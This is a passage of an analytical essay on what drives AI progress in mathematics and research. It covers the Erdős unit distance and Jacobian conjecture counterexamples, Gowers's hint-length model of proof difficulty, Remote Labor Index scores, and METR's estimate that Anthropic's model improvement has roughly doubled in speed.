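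Wood believes that experts with the right knowledge would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together and they had spent a similar amount of time on it. On this view, the problem had received too little attention, and the model did not need to reason better than those experts.

### Whether the model was less biased

The unit distance result is also the best evidence in the record that lower bias can give a system an advantage. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Daniel Litt suggests that people working on the problem may have anchored on the belief that Erdős was right. Shankar read the model's written reasoning and found that the model spent a large majority of it looking for a counterexample.

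The model may have had a different bias rather than less bias. Shankar mentions good intuition and a willingness to try long shots, but also a predisposition to attempt constructions. A system that always looks for counterexamples will do well on false conjectures and waste effort on true ones. Checking this explanation would require knowing how the model divides its effort on conjectures that turn out to be true.

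Some people avoided the bias and still failed. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered using increasingly complicated number systems. That approach involves many interacting choices and often fails after a lot of work. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can pursue such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

### How much persistence can achieve

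Gowers proposes a way to think about how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could reconstruct it from a set of hints that is *k* bits long, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice, such as whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. An expert without the hints could try every possible set, so the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

where *t* is the time needed to finish the proof once the hints are right. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length, because experts would be unlikely to try it.

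Suppose each attempt takes an hour and 1,000 copies work at once. Under the formula, a problem that needs ten bits of hints has 1,024 possibilities, which the copies can try in about an hour. A problem that needs thirty bits has about a billion, which would take them more than 120 years. Better judgment that saves ten bits therefore helps as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power.

Gowers guesses that the unit distance disproof needed only a fairly short set of hints, and that Guth and Katz's earlier proof of a closely related theorem would have needed a much longer one. If so, the result is consistent with a system that has encyclopedic knowledge and plenty of time. But Gowers also expects AI to soon solve many problems that people will find hard to explain this way. Shankar takes the stronger view that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas".

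A system that solves one famous problem after trying ten has shown more ability than one that does so after trying a thousand, so the number of problems tried matters as well as the number of attempts at each. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes OpenAI's statement that it ran a general-purpose model, without a scaffold for searching through proofs, on a collection of Erdős problems. Litt observes that the best autonomous results have come from running AI through whole lists of problems, whereas a mathematician chooses a few and tries to understand them deeply. Wood points out that the published result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

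Developers occasionally disclose how much work a system did to reach a result. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, in two sessions that produced 31 million tokens, very roughly the length of 200 books. That is far more than a person could write while working on one problem, but small compared with a search through billions of possibilities.

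### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that move points in space according to polynomial formulas. If such a function's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the function can be reversed near every point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form, held that the function can then be reversed everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable 5. This three-dimensional function sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed everywhere.

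A random search would have been very unlikely to succeed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains that the function has degree seven and a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has 120 adjustable coefficients. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients have to cancel. Anyone can check the finished example with a short calculation.

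Other mathematicians soon found a reason the counterexample works. A cubic polynomial with three different roots can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic. A small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to which factor and reverse the multiplication nearby. Tao shows that a suitable slice of this multiplication gives the counterexample, though one step still lacks a completely satisfying geometric explanation.

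How the model got there is much less clear. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* noted in July that neither the prompts nor the model's output were public, and suggested that the difficulty lay in finding a good way through an enormous space of possible formulas. That would depend at least partly on reasoning quality, but it might also have taken many attempts. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao said of AI mathematics in general that there is "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks".

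People already had the knowledge needed to find the counterexample. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows that very elementary mathematics is enough. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extends the geometric explanation to every higher dimension. The main idea was Gao's, and Claude Fable 5 gave some help with the proofs.

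A later result suggests how much it helps to know which way a question will turn out. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) concerns a related conjecture that would have implied the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false once the Jacobian conjecture was disproved. The author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to the related one might exist. The model produced one without further help. After seeing that example, Claude Fable 5 found a smaller one. In Gowers's terms, the prompt supplied the hint to look for a counterexample, which can be worth much more than a single bit of information when everyone believes the conjecture is true.

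### Work that is hard to check

A counterexample is easy to check once found, but much paid work has no such test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at that time met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

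The strongest of these models still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects, even though all the models are faster than people and have read far more. Speed and memory are not enough for this kind of work. But the work is not out of reach for AI, given how much the best score rose in about a year.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

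One reason for such a gap is that checking turns repeated attempts into better results. Suppose an agent has a 41.3 percent chance of doing a project acceptably, and its five attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one is acceptable is

1 − 0.587⁵ ≈ 93 percent

With a perfect test, the agent could submit an acceptable attempt whenever it had one, so it would succeed 93 percent of the time. If nobody can tell the attempts apart, choosing one at random leaves the rate at 41.3 percent. Some projects are probably beyond the agent however often it tries, so real attempts are not independent and the benefit of a test would be smaller. But the calculation shows that the same scale advantage can help a lot in mathematics and little in a field like graphic design.

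Checkable answers also help during training, because developers can reward correct ones automatically. A wide performance gap between tasks with easily checked answers and tasks without them therefore suggests that much of AI's lead in mathematics and programming depends on answers being easy to check. A system with generally better reasoning should also pull ahead where answers are hard to check, and rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are some evidence that this is happening. The evidence is not conclusive, because the models may also have had more training and used more computation on each project.

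### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI research can be partly checked because benchmarks can measure whether a new model is better than the last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

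METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 means that the models now gain in a year what used to take almost two:

| Analysis | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
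| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The result is lower when all developers are included, and METR suggests that Anthropic's figures for the earlier period may be too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

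The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the rate has risen to 1.9 times its earlier level, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) emphasizes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

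Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

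This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can speed up the improvement of AI outside small experiments. Anthropic's staff and its current models write code, run experiments and train a new model, while the current model's parameters stay the same, so this isn't evidence of one system editing itself. The company and its series of models improve together, more like an organization that keeps buying better tools than like a Gödel machine. Whether the process will keep accelerating depends on *r* in the growth model, which can't be determined from one measured speed-up. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

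People's share of the work may shrink. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Even then, a model would be designing its successors, which it could do without access to its own internal states.

METR's figures also don't show which of AI's properties helps the research. The index would rise faster if a laboratory's models produced better ideas, but also if thousands of copies wrote ordinary code quickly at all hours.

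### Advantages that arrive together

Newer systems usually differ from older ones in several ways at once. Suppose a system scores 40 on some test and its successor scores 70, after the developers doubled its training, let it reason for five times as long and removed some of its biases. We can't tell from the two scores how much each change contributed to the 30-point gain. Comparing more generations would help little unless the three changes sometimes happened separately.

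Developers and contest organizers could separate some of these combined factors without building anything new. They could run one model on the Remote Labor Index at several effort settings to measure the value of extra computation. Giving professional forecasters the same articles that the bots collect would help separate the effect of information from the effect of judgment. A company that announced a mathematical result could also publish every problem it tried and the number of attempts at each.

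The effect of introspective access is especially hard to find in the record. None of these cases includes two systems that differ only in whether they can report their internal states. The reasoning that Shankar read does not count as introspective access, because outsiders can read it too. Introspection might still contribute something, but comparing current models can't reveal its effect if they all have about the same small amount of it.

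Researchers could measure how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength because the program could still play Go with search turned off. They cannot separate a language model's breadth of knowledge from its reasoning in this way, because the same parameters store its knowledge and determine how well it reasons.
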